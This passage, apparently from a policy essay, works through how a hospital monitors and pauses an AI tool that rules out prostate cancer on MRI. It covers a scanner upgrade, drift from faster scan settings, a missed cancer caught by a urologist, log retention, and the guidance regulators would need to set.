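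While the system is paused, radiologists read every scan. This adds 50 scans a month across the hospital, or about 12.5 hours of reading, so the hospital needs an agreement for extra sessions or one with a partner hospital. Radiologists also need some spare time for technical failures. Sunoqrot and colleagues tested other prostate software and had technical problems in 6 of 89 cases. At that rate, this hospital would have about 135 such cases a year.

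Each time the software runs, staff should use the ordinary reporting system to record its output, whether anyone overrode it, and a brief reason. Shojaei and colleagues propose these fields because they add little work. For every update, the clinical lead also records who approved it and which checks they made. The group reviews the whole plan once a year and whenever the software or a scanner changes.

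### A scanner upgrade

In January, the manufacturer upgrades the software on the hospital's second scanner. Nobody can predict how this will affect the AI. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, two breast cancer models did better after such an update and one did worse. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated an update that sharpened the images, and the balance between missed cases and false alarms shifted immediately. The hospital may also be unable to undo the upgrade, since *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that hospitals can't always reverse such changes.

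Under the plan, the upgrade itself is therefore enough reason for the physicist to pause rule-outs on that scanner. Radiologists then read all its scans while the AI runs in the background. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends matching the amount of re-testing to the size of the change, and processing some of the same slides on the old and new systems. A radiology department can't easily scan the same men twice, so it compares the AI with its radiologists instead. After 300 scans, or three and a half months, the AI would have ruled out about 90. If 5% of those contained a visible cancer, the radiologists would almost certainly have found at least one. They find none, so the clinical lead restarts the rule-outs.

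Afterwards, the operators gradually begin to use the faster scan settings that came with the upgrade. The faster images hide small tumours, so the AI assigns high confidence to more scans than it should. The share of scans it rules out on this scanner rises from 30% by two percentage points a month.

Each month's change is too small to notice among about 83 scans. But after five months, the AI has ruled out 150 scans instead of the expected 125, a difference of 2.7 standard deviations. The audit has covered only about 15 of those 150. Even if 3% of the ruled-out scans contained a missed cancer, the audit would have had only a 37% chance of finding one.

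The physicist sorts the logs by scan setting, sees that the excess comes from the faster one, and pauses rule-outs at that setting. This requires suitable logs and switches, so the hospital had to ask about them before buying. Radiologists re-read the scans that the AI had ruled out at the faster setting, and the hospital informs the manufacturer. The operators go back to the old setting until someone has tested the faster one.

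The monthly check would not detect a drop in accuracy if the share of rule-outs stayed the same. The hospital would then depend on the audit, later biopsies and doctors who doubt a result to notice the drop.

### A rule-out that a urologist questions

A 66-year-old man has a PSA of 7, and the software rules out cancer. Six months later, two tests show a PSA of 11, and he has no urinary infection to explain the rise. In the trial that Aloufi and colleagues followed up, two raised results without an infection were grounds for considering further tests.

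His urologist looks at the old report. It is labelled as an AI report, as Nash and colleagues recommend, so the urologist asks for a human reading instead of assuming that a radiologist had read the scan. The duty radiologist sees a suspicious area, and a biopsy finds significant cancer.

System-level oversight would probably not have helped this man, because his scan had a one in ten chance of being audited. He was protected because his doctor knew his history and could insist on a second look without having to justify it. The hospital could add some protection by holding back each rule-out, as with autonomous chest X-ray reports. A prostate MRI report is seldom urgent, so the hospital could hold it for a few days.

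The data manager passes the biopsy result to the clinical lead, who secures the scan, the output, the confidence score and the software version. This is possible only if the hospital has kept those records. Article 26(6) requires hospitals to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. Six months is too short for prostate cancer. Aloufi and colleagues describe four men whose cancers were found between 48 and 88 months after a negative scan, though some may have been new cancers.

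Next, the clinical lead has to find out whether the software made an avoidable mistake. A radiologist who knows about the biopsy will find the tumour easy to see, so the lead adds the scan to another radiologist's list without comment. If that radiologist also calls it negative, the software did no worse than that reader did.

Even at a 1% miss rate, the hospital should expect six missed cancers a year, so one doesn't justify switching the software off, though two or three from one scanner in a short time might. Shojaei and colleagues treat any missed or delayed diagnosis of significant cancer as an incident, and want hospitals to report a cluster as a suspected serious incident. The manufacturer then normally has 15 days to report it to the authority, or 10 if a patient has died.

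Shojaei and colleagues also advise against local fixes during an investigation. The physicist shouldn't quietly raise the threshold, because this could hide the cause of the problem. The hospital can still pause the rule-outs, because this doesn't change the software, and its duty to suspend a risky system may require it.

### What guidance would have to specify

The hospital had to invent most of this plan. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished European standard for high-risk AI, on the provider's quality management. Shojaei and colleagues ask regulators for minimum oversight actions, thresholds for escalation, rules on documentation and a clear division of work between hospitals and manufacturers. For a system like this one, healthcare guidance would have to settle at least the following:

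- Tasks: which ones need a named person and a deputy, and which of them a hospital may share with others.
- Experience: how many scans a radiologist must have read before auditing the software, and what the person who checks the logs must be able to do.
- Error rate: how many missed cancers are acceptable, and how sure the hospital must be of staying below that number. A target of 5% takes about 60 re-reads and a target of 1% about 300, so a rule to "audit regularly" leaves the main cost undecided.
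- Proof of an error: whether a suspicious re-read is enough or only a biopsy counts.
- Changes: which scanner and software changes must pause the rule-outs, and how many scans staff must check before a restart.
- Stopping: who may pause the system without permission, who may restart it, and how much reading capacity the hospital must hold in reserve.
- Records: how long to keep the logs for a disease that may take years to appear.
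- The manufacturer's part: results for each type of scanner, logs that the hospital can read, and a way to switch off rule-outs for one scanner or setting.

The error rate should be decided first, because the number of re-reads, the staff hours and the smallest hospital that can manage alone all depend on it. It is also the decision a hospital is least suited to make by itself, since it has a financial interest in a lenient rate.
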